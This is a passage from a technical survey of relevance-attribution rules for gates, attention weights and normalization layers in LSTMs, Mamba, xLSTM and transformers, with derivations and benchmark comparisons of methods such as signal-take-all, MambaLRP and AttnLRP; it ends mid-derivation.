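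Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the signal-take-all rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. The rule assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the layer above sends the product little relevance. The rule therefore accounts for the gate's value but not for why the gate has that value, because no relevance passes through the gate to the inputs that opened or closed it.

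### Deriving the signal-take-all rule

Arras and colleagues later derived the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. This method treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the unit's inputs and expands the function around a nearby root, a point where it equals zero. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The relevance of the product is then approximately

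$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c$$

where the constant $c$ makes the formula match the actual relevance at the current input. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function is zero only where $z_s = 0$. The nearest root is $(z_g, 0)$, which leaves the gate unchanged and removes the signal. The first-order terms of the expansion around this point are

$$R_g = \mathrm{sigmoid}'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\;c\,(z_g - z_g) = 0$$

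$$R_s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\;c\,(z_s - 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_g)\,z_s\,c$$

The gate receives nothing. The signal should receive all of $\hat R$, but its term contains $z_s$ where $\hat R$ contains $\tanh(z_s)$. The term is only 8% too large at $z_s = 0.5$, but at $z_s = 2$, where tanh is close to its maximum, it is more than twice the available relevance. The rule gives the signal exactly $R$ despite this mismatch. If the signal uses the identity or ReLU instead of tanh, the expansion is exact.

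Treating $c$ as a constant is a second approximation, because $c$ stands for everything that happens after the product, and in a real network that can also depend on $z_g$ and $z_s$.

Because the gate's sigmoid is never zero, every root of the product has $z_s = 0$, and the gate's term is zero there. The derivation therefore does not measure how much the gate matters. It amounts to choosing a baseline in which the gate keeps its current value and the signal is zero. If the signal also passes through a sigmoid, the product has no root and the derivation does not apply.

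### Following relevance through the memory cell

The memory update $c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}$ is a sum of two products. Write $p_t = i_t z_t$ for the new content after gating. For a single cell, the epsilon rule without its stabilizer divides the relevance of $c_t$ in proportion to the two terms, and the signal-take-all rule then passes the second share entirely to the old memory:

$$R(p_t) = \frac{p_t}{c_t}\,R(c_t), \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t)$$

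Repeating this for $k$ steps gives

$$R(p_{t-k}) = \big(f_t\, f_{t-1} \cdots f_{t-k+1}\big)\; p_{t-k}\; \frac{R(c_t)}{c_t}$$

The last factor is the same for every step, so the relevance of old content shrinks with the product of all the forget gates since it was stored. If every forget gate is 0.9, content from 50 steps earlier keeps 0.5% of its original weight. At 0.99 it keeps 61%. Unrolling the memory update gives $c_t$ as a sum of exactly these terms, so the same decay occurs in the forward pass and the scores correctly reflect what is left in the cell.

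This calculation assumes that the new content depends only on the current input. In a standard LSTM it also depends on the previous output $y_{t-1}$, which opens a second path into the past. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, writes out the full recursion:

$$R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t) + R(y_{t-1})$$

The second term is the relevance that $y_{t-1}$ receives for contributing to the new content at step $t$. Through this path, an early word can receive relevance even if a forget gate later erases it from the cell. Neither path runs through a gate's own inputs. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) also traces relevance through individual LSTM cells. It gives each neuron a normalized share of the relevance of the layer above, and these shares define the relevance of any path or set of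 neurons.

### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced a different method for LSTMs, contextual decomposition. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method runs the network forward while keeping every hidden state as a sum of two parts, $\beta$ for the chosen phrase and $\gamma$ for everything else. It replaces the sigmoid and tanh functions with linear approximations, so that each gate and each signal also splits into two parts. Leaving biases aside, their product is

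$$(\beta_g + \gamma_g)(\beta_s + \gamma_s) = \beta_g\beta_s + \beta_g\gamma_s + \gamma_g\beta_s + \gamma_g\gamma_s$$

The method assigns the first term to the phrase. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that the two middle terms are interactions between the phrase and its surroundings, and that the method counts them as part of "everything else". The phrase's final score is the contribution of its $\beta$ to the output.

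When one word controls a gate and another supplies the signal, contextual decomposition gives neither word credit for the product when scored alone, but gives all of it to a phrase that contains both. It can therefore detect interactions that scores for single words miss. It needs a separate forward pass for each word or phrase, and its accuracy depends on the linear approximations it uses.

### Tests on movie reviews and arithmetic

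Two studies from 2019 compared these methods on standard LSTMs. The sentiment model read movie reviews in both directions and assigned them to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was only 46.3% on the five classes and 82.9% when distinguishing positive from negative. Arras and colleagues scored the words in the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words, always with respect to the correct class. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified ones, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise accuracy.

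When up to five words were deleted from correctly classified sentences, signal-take-all matched leave-one-out and contextual decomposition. The other three LRP rules did about as well as random scores. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the comparison for deletions of up to three words, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and leave-one-out, measured by the change in predicted probability, is 100.

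| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-proportional | −1 | −1 |
| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

Leave-one-out has an advantage on this test because the two measure nearly the same thing. Signal-take-all came close to leave-one-out on the first measure, using a single forward and backward pass.

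For the arithmetic test, Arras and colleagues trained 50 one-cell LSTMs on addition and another 50 on subtraction. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the researchers then scored each network's inputs on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table gives the correlation between each number and its score, averaged over the 50 networks, and the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two relevant numbers. The ideal correlation is 100%, or −100% for the second number in subtraction.

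| Method | Addition: first, second | Share | Subtraction: first, second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995%, 99.995% | 99.95% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient×Input | 99.96%, 99.95% | 99.7% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 99.99%, 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997%, 99.997% | 99.9% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Equal split | 29.0%, 51.5% | 54.1% | 7.7%, −28.9% | 42.3% |
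| Absolute-proportional | 7.0%, 12.4% | 18.0% | 1.2%, −23.0% | 15.1% |
| Proportional | 0.8%, 10.1% | 18.1% | 3.1%, −8.4% | 15.0% |

On subtraction, the two proportional rules did no better than spreading the score evenly over the 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two numbers. One likely reason equal split failed is that it sends half of each product's relevance to the gate, even if the gate is always open, and from there to whatever input arrives at that step.

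Leave-one-out and contextual decomposition passed the addition test but failed the subtraction test. A network can add without knowing the order of the numbers, but to subtract it must remember which came first, and it uses its gates to do this. Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out fails because the networks always saw two relevant numbers in training and respond erratically when one is missing. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because some gates are close to 0 or 1, where a linear approximation of the sigmoid is poor. The results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the correlation of −25.9%.

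The arithmetic test somewhat favors signal-take-all. A network with a single memory cell has to pass the numbers through the signal, and this rule assigns all the relevance to the signal. Arras and colleagues report that the rule's results got worse when they added cells, which they take as a sign that larger LSTMs also store the numbers' values in their gates.

Results from a larger model are harder to interpret. Hao applied signal-take-all to an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", the model always chose correctly, but the subject had the largest score in only 65% of cases. The only other word before the verb is "the", which is the same in singular and plural, so the rule may have given the largest score to the wrong word. The model may also use the article to recognize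 the subject, since capitalizing the first word of each sentence improved its accuracy on most sentence types. Across sentence types, the subject ranked first more often where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.65.

### The moneybag and the coins

Arras and colleagues also found a case where signal-take-all misses an essential cause. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line where it can find a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the reward comes at the end of the game. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events and moves, then used LRP to find out which events and moves had led to the reward.

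They had simplified this LSTM to make it easier to explain. It has no forget gate or output gate, and its signal passes through a scaled sigmoid, so the memory never decreases:

$$z_t = a\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}$$

The signal depends only on the current input, and the input gate depends only on earlier outputs of the memory cells. The trained network stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag, and this memory opened the input gate of a coin counter. The moneybag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate.

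Signal-take-all assigned all the relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The proportional and equal-split rules assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. They lost a little relevance, mainly in the input gate of the first time step.

An idealized game shows how large the error can be. Suppose the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins worth 1 each. Signal-take-all gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0, although the reward would fall from 3 to 0 without the moneybag. Equal split gives each coin 0.5 and the moneybag 1.5, which reaches it through the gates.

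The experiment uses individual games to illustrate the problem and has no statistics over many runs. The simplified design also makes the failure complete, because the input gate is the only connection from one memory cell to another. In a standard LSTM, some credit could still reach the moneybag through the signal. But the example still shows that signal-take-all's success on reviews and arithmetic depends on what the network stores in its gates. A user who does not know what the gates store could run both signal-take-all and equal split and look for inputs that only equal split credits.

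### Selective state-space models

Mamba and other selective state-space models also keep a running memory:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Mamba computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input. They act much like an LSTM's forget, input and output gates, and old content decays with the product of the $A_t$. Each Mamba block then multiplies the recurrence's output by one more gate, the SiLU of a projection of the block's input.

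MambaLRP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, uses two rules for these products. The signal-take-all rule treats $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the sigmoid inside each SiLU, $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, as constants. For the block's final gate, MambaLRP uses the equal-split rule, which removes the doubling that Gradient×Input causes.

The SiLU needs its own rule because Gradient×Input adds a term, $z^2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}'(z)$, to the function's value. At $z = 2$ this makes the score 24% too large. At $z = -2$ the score has the wrong sign: it is +0.18, while the SiLU outputs −0.24.

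Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing inputs in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and taking the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. Random relevance scores give a difference of about zero. On an image model, MambaLRP scored 4.715, compared with 2.676 for the best attention-based method, 2.548 for a simpler version of LRP, 1.217 for Integrated Gradients and −0.018 for Gradient×Input. It also came first on four text datasets with models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, sometimes by a small margin, such as 5.397 to 5.199.

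The next table shows what happened when they removed or replaced one part of the method.

| Version of MambaLRP | Movie reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradient through SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary gradient through the final gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Final gate held constant (signal-take-all) | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Ordinary gradient through $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | 0.577 | 0.144 |

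Holding $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant accounts for most of the improvement. For the final gate, equal split worked better than signal-take-all, the reverse of the result for LSTMs. Even the ordinary gradient, which counts the product twice, did better than holding this gate constant. Conservation does not explain this ranking, because signal-take-all conserves relevance and the ordinary gradient does not. The reason may be that the final gate carries content of its own. Unlike a sigmoid, a SiLU can exceed 1 or become negative, so it can amplify the signal or reverse its sign. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test giving all relevance to the gate, because that would cut off the branch that carries information over long distances.

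Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, got a less favorable result for MambaLRP on a copying task. They trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on its original. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the right tokens from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. MambaLRP reached 0.40, and their own method, LaTIM, reached 0.88. LaTIM writes each block's output as a sum of contributions from individual tokens, with the gates fixed at their actual values.

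The comparison is not quite fair to MambaLRP, because Pitorro and Treviso took their heatmaps from the layer where the model had learned to copy, while MambaLRP is designed to follow relevance through the whole network. On translation, they checked the scores against known pairs of matching words. MambaLRP made fewer errors than a version of LaTIM that also combines all layers, with error rates of 0.50 and 0.68 for the smaller model on German sentences aligned by hand. LaTIM's error rate was lower, at 0.46, when it used only its best layer.

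LaTIM is also only approximate, because the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso eliminated this error by removing the SiLU before the memory and training the model further. Translation quality hardly changed. The modified model scored 83.3, compared with 83.6 for one that kept the SiLU and received the same extra training. As with the simplified LSTM of Arras and colleagues, changing the network can be an alternative to finding a better attribution rule.

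### Giving credit to the selection parameters

MambaLRP gives an input no credit for its effect on $A_t$, $B_t$ or $C_t$, just as signal-take-all gives no credit for an effect on the gates of an LSTM. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives these parameters a share of the credit. It explains the difference between the model's outputs for an image and a reference image. For a product of two factors, it uses the same formula as Integrated Gradients. In VMamba, the model it explains, the input term has three factors: a step size $\tau_t$, the matrix $B_t$ and the content $u_t$. Each factor gets the effect of its own change, half of each joint effect it has with one other factor, and a third of the joint effect of all three.

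Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP on 1,000 images, using the same kind of deletion score as MambaLRP's developers. When they replaced deleted pixels with the average color, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When they used blurred pixels instead, MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared on both models. MambaLIFT is also much slower, taking 3 to 9 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

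Neither score depends mainly on how the method treats products. Both methods use a modified rule for convolution layers that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the layer's output. Without this modification, scores on a separate set of images fell from 3.85 to 1.89 for MambaLRP and from 4.10 to 2.79 for MambaLIFT. The VMamba models in this study also lack the final gate, so they offer no further evidence on whether to split it or hold it constant.

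Kakati and Puhan then compared different ways of dividing the three-factor product, all of which conserve the total. Grouping the factors in pairs, in any order, hardly changed the ranking of pixels, with a correlation of at least 0.995 with the symmetric rule. Letting the factors change one after another, with each joint effect going to the factor that changes last, lowered the correlation to about 0.83 or 0.85. The reference image mattered far more, as maps computed with a black reference and with an average-color reference had a correlation of only 0.11.

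MambaLIFT assigns relevance to the selection parameters, but this relevance did not predict the parameters' effects. Kakati and Puhan reset these parameters to their reference values in one block at a time and measured the drop in the output. Across three kinds of reference, the correlation between this drop and the parameters' relevance was between −0.12 and −0.01, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 for the content that enters the memory. Relevance and the drop agree when the input and the reference are almost identical. With ordinary references, the parameters and the content change together, so relevance includes a share of their joint effects, whereas resetting only one factor measures a different quantity. MambaLIFT's scores for the selection parameters therefore divide the output consistently, but they are a poor guide to the effect of changing those parameters.

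### Exponential gates in xLSTM

xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, changes both the gates and the signal. One of its two versions, the mLSTM, has a matrix as its memory. *xLSTMTime* (2024) describes the update, which in standard notation is

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $v_t$ and $k_t$ are a value and a key, as in attention. The input gate is an exponential, and the forget gate can be a sigmoid or an exponential (*Classification of assembly tasks combining multiple primitive actions using Transformers and xLSTMs*, 2025). An exponential gate can exceed 1, so it is no longer the fraction of the signal that passes. The Taylor argument for signal-take-all still works, because an exponential, like a sigmoid, is never zero. But the argument only excludes the gate from receiving credit. The signal is a product of a value and a key, and either can be zero, so the argument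 does not determine how to divide credit between them.

The decay of old content also remains. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports on mLSTM models trained to imitate the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The original model directs most of its attention to the first token, but the imitations had difficulty retaining that token, especially on longer inputs. The paper suggests that the forget gate is the cause. If so, low relevance for early tokens would accurately reflect what the model has forgotten. Pitorro and Treviso expect their decomposition to work for the mLSTM too, but they tested it only on Mamba.

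## Attention with the weights held fixed

An attention head computes its weights from the same tokens that it averages, so Gradient×Input assigns credit through both the weights and the values. Ali and colleagues calculated how much extra relevance this creates and found a worse problem in the normalization layers. Their fix treats the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants. Researchers still use it in 2026, although it gives no credit to the information that made a head attend to one token instead of another.

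### Extra relevance from the attention weights

The value matrix is an ordinary linear layer, so we can leave it out and write the head as

$$y_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x'_j$$

The head attends to the tokens $x_i$, and the token $x'_j$ supplies the query. The matrix $M$ combines the key and query matrices with the scaling factor, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are the softmax of the scores $s_{ij}$. In self-attention, $x_i$ and $x'_j$ come from the same sequence of tokens.

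Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the model's output $f$ with respect to $y_j$. The gradient with respect to a token is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, g_j + \sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_i - y_j)^\top g_j\;\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_i}$$

The first sum is the token's effect as content. The second is its effect on the weights: a higher score for token $i$ pulls $y_j$ toward $x_i$. Gradient×Input multiplies this gradient by $x_i$. Because the score is linear in $x_i$, multiplying its derivative by $x_i$ gives back $s_{ij}$, and adding up the tokens gives

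$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j) + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s, x)^\top g_j, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_j(s,x) = \sum_i a_{ij}\, s_{ij}\,(x_i - y_j)$$

The extra term contains the covariance between scores and token vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. The query affects the output only through the scores, which are also linear in the query, so the query tokens receive the same covariance term again. The total is

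$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s, x)^\top g_j$$

Ali and colleagues state this result for scores and tokens whose attention-weighted averages are zero. The result holds without this assumption, because each extra term in the general formula in their appendix is already a covariance.

The extra relevance is zero if all scores are equal or all attended tokens are the same. It is close to zero if one token gets nearly all the attention, because the softmax output then barely changes with the scores. It matters most when a head divides its attention and the tokens with higher scores push the output in a consistent direction. Ali and colleagues expect scores and tokens to covary in practice, since the head computes the scores from the tokens.

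A head with two one-dimensional tokens shows the effect. Let $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, $M = 1$ and the query $x' = 0.549$. The scores are 0.549 and −0.549, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The last column shows how much the output falls when we delete a token or set the query to zero.

| | As content | Through the weights | Gradient×Input | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
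| Token 1 | 0.750 | 0.206 | 0.956 | 1.5 |
| Token 2 | −0.250 | 0.206 | −0.044 | −0.5 |
| Query | 0 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.500 | 0.824 | 1.324 | |

The covariance is 0.412, and the sum of the Gradient×Input scores exceeds the output by twice that amount. Token 2 lowers the output, but its score is almost zero because its positive contribution through the attention weights cancels most of the negative contribution from its content.

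The covariance term can also reduce the total. With tokens of 3 and 1 and a query of −0.549, the output is 1.5, but the scores sum to only 0.676. Gradient×Input can therefore give too much relevance to one head and too little to another, which can change the ranking of the inputs.

### Why relevance nearly vanishes in normalization layers

A normalization layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation:

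$$y_i = \big(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]\big)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The normalization is another product of two quantities that depend on the input. Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves relevance, so any loss comes from the second factor.

The sum of Gradient×Input scores equals the rate at which the output changes when we multiply all inputs by a number $t$, starting from $t = 1$. For the normalization layer,

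$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{t\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x])}{\sqrt{\epsilon + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x]}}\,\Bigg|_{t=1} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) y_i$$

The layer therefore passes on only this fraction of its relevance:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 remains, because doubling every input also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the output almost unchanged. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the layer is homogeneous of degree 0 in the sense of Euler's theorem. The individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

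When one part of a model contributes less to the sum that enters a normalization layer, the layer amplifies all the other parts, and the gradient correctly includes this compensation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that standard gradients therefore underestimate a component's importance. It holds the standard deviation constant, as Ali and colleagues do, so that the score measures a component's contribution before the rescaling.

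### Holding both factors constant

With the attention weights held constant, the head is a linear layer, and the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, a_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, a_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

This is the value-only rule, which Ali and colleagues call the AH-rule and later papers call CP-LRP. It is the signal-take-all rule with the attention weight as the gate. You and colleagues note that the weights, queries and keys all get zero relevance. In the two-token example, the rule's scores are in the "as content" column and sum to the output. The corresponding LN-rule for normalization holds $1/\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$ constant and treats the rest of the layer as linear.

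Neither rule needs its own backward pass. In the software library PyTorch, `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the gradient computation treat them as constants. The repair adds one such call to each layer:

```python
y = attn.detach() @ v                              # attention head
y = (x - mean) / torch.sqrt(var + eps).detach()    # normalization
```

The modification does not change the model's output, and ordinary Gradient×Input on the modified code gives the LRP scores. It also saves time, because the backward pass skips the softmax and the standard deviation. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient×Input.

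They first checked conservation on two models, a classifier of movie-review sentences and a two-layer graph transformer that recognized handwritten digits. With the repair, the scores summed to almost the model's output, and biases probably explain most of the remaining difference. Without it, the sums were far from the output, and on digits they tended to fall as the output rose.

Ali and colleagues' main experiment was an insertion test on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability for five of these datasets; higher is better.

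| Method | Movie reviews | Review sentences | Hateful tweets | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalization constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

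The full repair came first on all nine datasets, ahead of every attention-based method in the comparison. It also came first on all nine in a second test, which removed the least relevant inputs and measured how much the output changed.

Most of the improvement came from the normalization layers. Averaged over the nine datasets, the full repair raised the area by 0.055, fixing only the normalization raised it by 0.049, and fixing only the attention weights raised it by 0.009. On movie reviews, fixing only the attention weights made the result slightly worse. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the normalization rule but much weaker evidence for ignoring queries and keys.

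The results on the digits show that an explanation can rank inputs well even if its scores do not add up to a meaningful total. Unmodified Gradient×Input had its worst conservation failure there, yet its area was only 0.006 below that of the full repair.

### Earlier rules that used both factors

Several earlier LRP variants for transformers passed relevance through both the attention weights and the values. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used the proportional rule, which can be as unstable for attention as it is for LSTM gates.

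They needed scores only for whole attention heads, so they stopped the backward pass at the heads, summed each head's relevance and averaged it over many sentences. In each layer, a few heads received most of the relevance. A separate experiment without LRP also suggested that few heads matter. When the researchers removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points. Heads with a recognizable role, such as attending to the neighboring word, were removed last. But a rule that finds important heads on average may still give unreliable scores for the words of a single sentence.

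Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, carried relevance all the way to the words. Their aim was to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. For softmax, normalization and residual connections, they used a Taylor expansion around zero:

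$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

Here $f_j$ is one output of the layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. They then kept only the positive terms and divided the relevance in proportion to them.

For a normalization layer, these terms are the Gradient×Input terms, which nearly cancel. Discarding the negative terms and rescaling the rest restores the total, so the near-cancellation can no longer be seen in the sum. Without negative terms, no word can count against a prediction. Voita and colleagues chose this setting because the version with negative terms did not give reasonable patterns in heatmaps, but visual inspection is weak support for such a choice.

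Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, started from a rule that gives each factor of a matrix product the full relevance, which doubles the total. They therefore rescaled the two results. If $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the sums of the scores for factors $u$ and $v$, the rescaled sums are

$$\bar S_u = \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\,S, \qquad \bar S_v = \frac{|S_v|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\,S$$

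where $S$ is the relevance of the product. Since both factors start with the full amount, each ends up with half, as under the equal-split rule.

The same rescaling applies to residual connections. Suppose one branch contributes 148.4 and the other −147.4, for a sum of 1. If the relevance is also 1, the usual rule gives the branches scores of 148.4 and −147.4. Rescaling changes these to 0.502 and 0.498, which are stable but no longer show that the second branch cancelled most of the first.

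Chefer and colleagues prove that rescaling conserves relevance in additions and matrix products. Arras and colleagues nevertheless exclude this method and Voita and colleagues' 2020 method from their comparison, saying that neither conserves relevance within the attention layer and that both can be numerically unstable. The proof does not cover the softmax, which may explain the disagreement. In any case, the final heatmap does not divide the output among the inputs, because Chefer and colleagues multiply each attention weight's relevance by its gradient, keep the positive results, average them over heads and multiply the resulting matrices across layers.

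### Later use and a hidden failure

Several later methods hold the same two quantities constant. Arras and colleagues note that ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method for language models, does so, although it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. DAVE, a recent method for image transformers, also does so, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this to build graphs of how a language model's internal features influence one another. With attention and normalization frozen, and approximations in place of the MLPs, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

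*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends the value-only rule to image transformers that reduce resolution from stage to stage. In the paper's tests, the rule retained 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's way of passing relevance through the softmax.

They also found that missing a single normalization layer can ruin the result without raising an error. Software often applies the fix by replacing a standard normalization class, but a variant of that class may run its own code, which the replacement doesn't change. The relevance below that layer then sums to zero. HiLRP stops if any normalization layer runs unmodified. The researchers needed the same fix to explain the cosine similarity of two images, because cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of its inputs.

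Common tests can miss this failure. On the image model EfficientViT-B2, AttnLRP without rules for the additional layers gave scores that summed to zero, yet the highest-scoring pixel was inside the object in 93% of images, compared with 97% for HiLRP. The sum of the scores is a better check for this error, but even HiLRP's pixel scores summed to only 13% to 77% of the output on five models, mainly because it uses a rule for the image-processing layers that favors positive contributions.

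### Credit for the copied token, none for the match

The value-only rule shows what a head copied but not why it copied that token. Induction heads illustrate this gap. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them as heads that attend to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token and make the model more likely to output the token they attend to. In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it. The induction head then compares the current token with these records and copies the token at the position that matches.

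Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The second "Aunt" affects this match through the query, and information about the first "Aunt" affects it through the key. Attribution with the attention weights held fixed gives neither any credit for the match. The graph for this prompt had direct connections from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it did not show why the model predicted that word.

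The value-only rule can miss a large effect. In an idealized example, the value at "Sally" would add 10 to the score for "Sally" if it got all the attention, and the other values add nothing. With an attention weight of 0.95, the head adds 9.5, and the rule attributes all of it to "Sally". If we replace the second "Aunt" with a word that lowers this weight to 0.05, the head adds only 0.5. The rule attributed nothing to the second "Aunt" in this head, but replacing it removed 9 of the 9.5 points. A conservation check would not detect this, because the original attributions sum to exactly 9.5.

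In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) confirm that the information the value-only rule leaves out affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions. At the "Sally" token, they found features that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. They suppressed these features only where the relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, computed their attention scores, and left the values unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead, although the value-only rule assigns zero relevance to the route through the attention scores.

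The same problem affects tasks that involve more than copying. When asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer mainly to the "B" in the list of options and left out how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". They chose their case studies to avoid it, so their successes do not show how often frozen attention is good enough.

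Freezing the normalization factor also has a drawback, because the scores then leave out how the rest of the network compensates for a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to internal activations in the original model and in its frozen version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more over further layers, especially in size. They suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, though the approximated MLPs also contribute to the overall mismatch.

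## Sending credit through the softmax to queries and keys

The value-only rule gives no credit to whatever made a head attend to one token instead of another. AttnLRP, the LRP variant of Achtibat and colleagues, gives some by passing relevance backward through the attention weights, the softmax, and the products of queries and keys. It does better than the value-only rule on several language models and worse on others. Much of the relevance it sends to the weights never reaches a token, and sources differ on whether this violates conservation.

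### The three steps

For one query $q$, a head computes the scores $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}$, turns them into weights $a_i$ with a softmax, and outputs $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$. AttnLRP works through these operations in reverse.

The first step divides the relevance of each output component $y_p$ among the products $a_i v_{ip}$ in proportion to their size, and then splits each product's share equally between weight and value. Leaving out the small stabilizing constant, this gives

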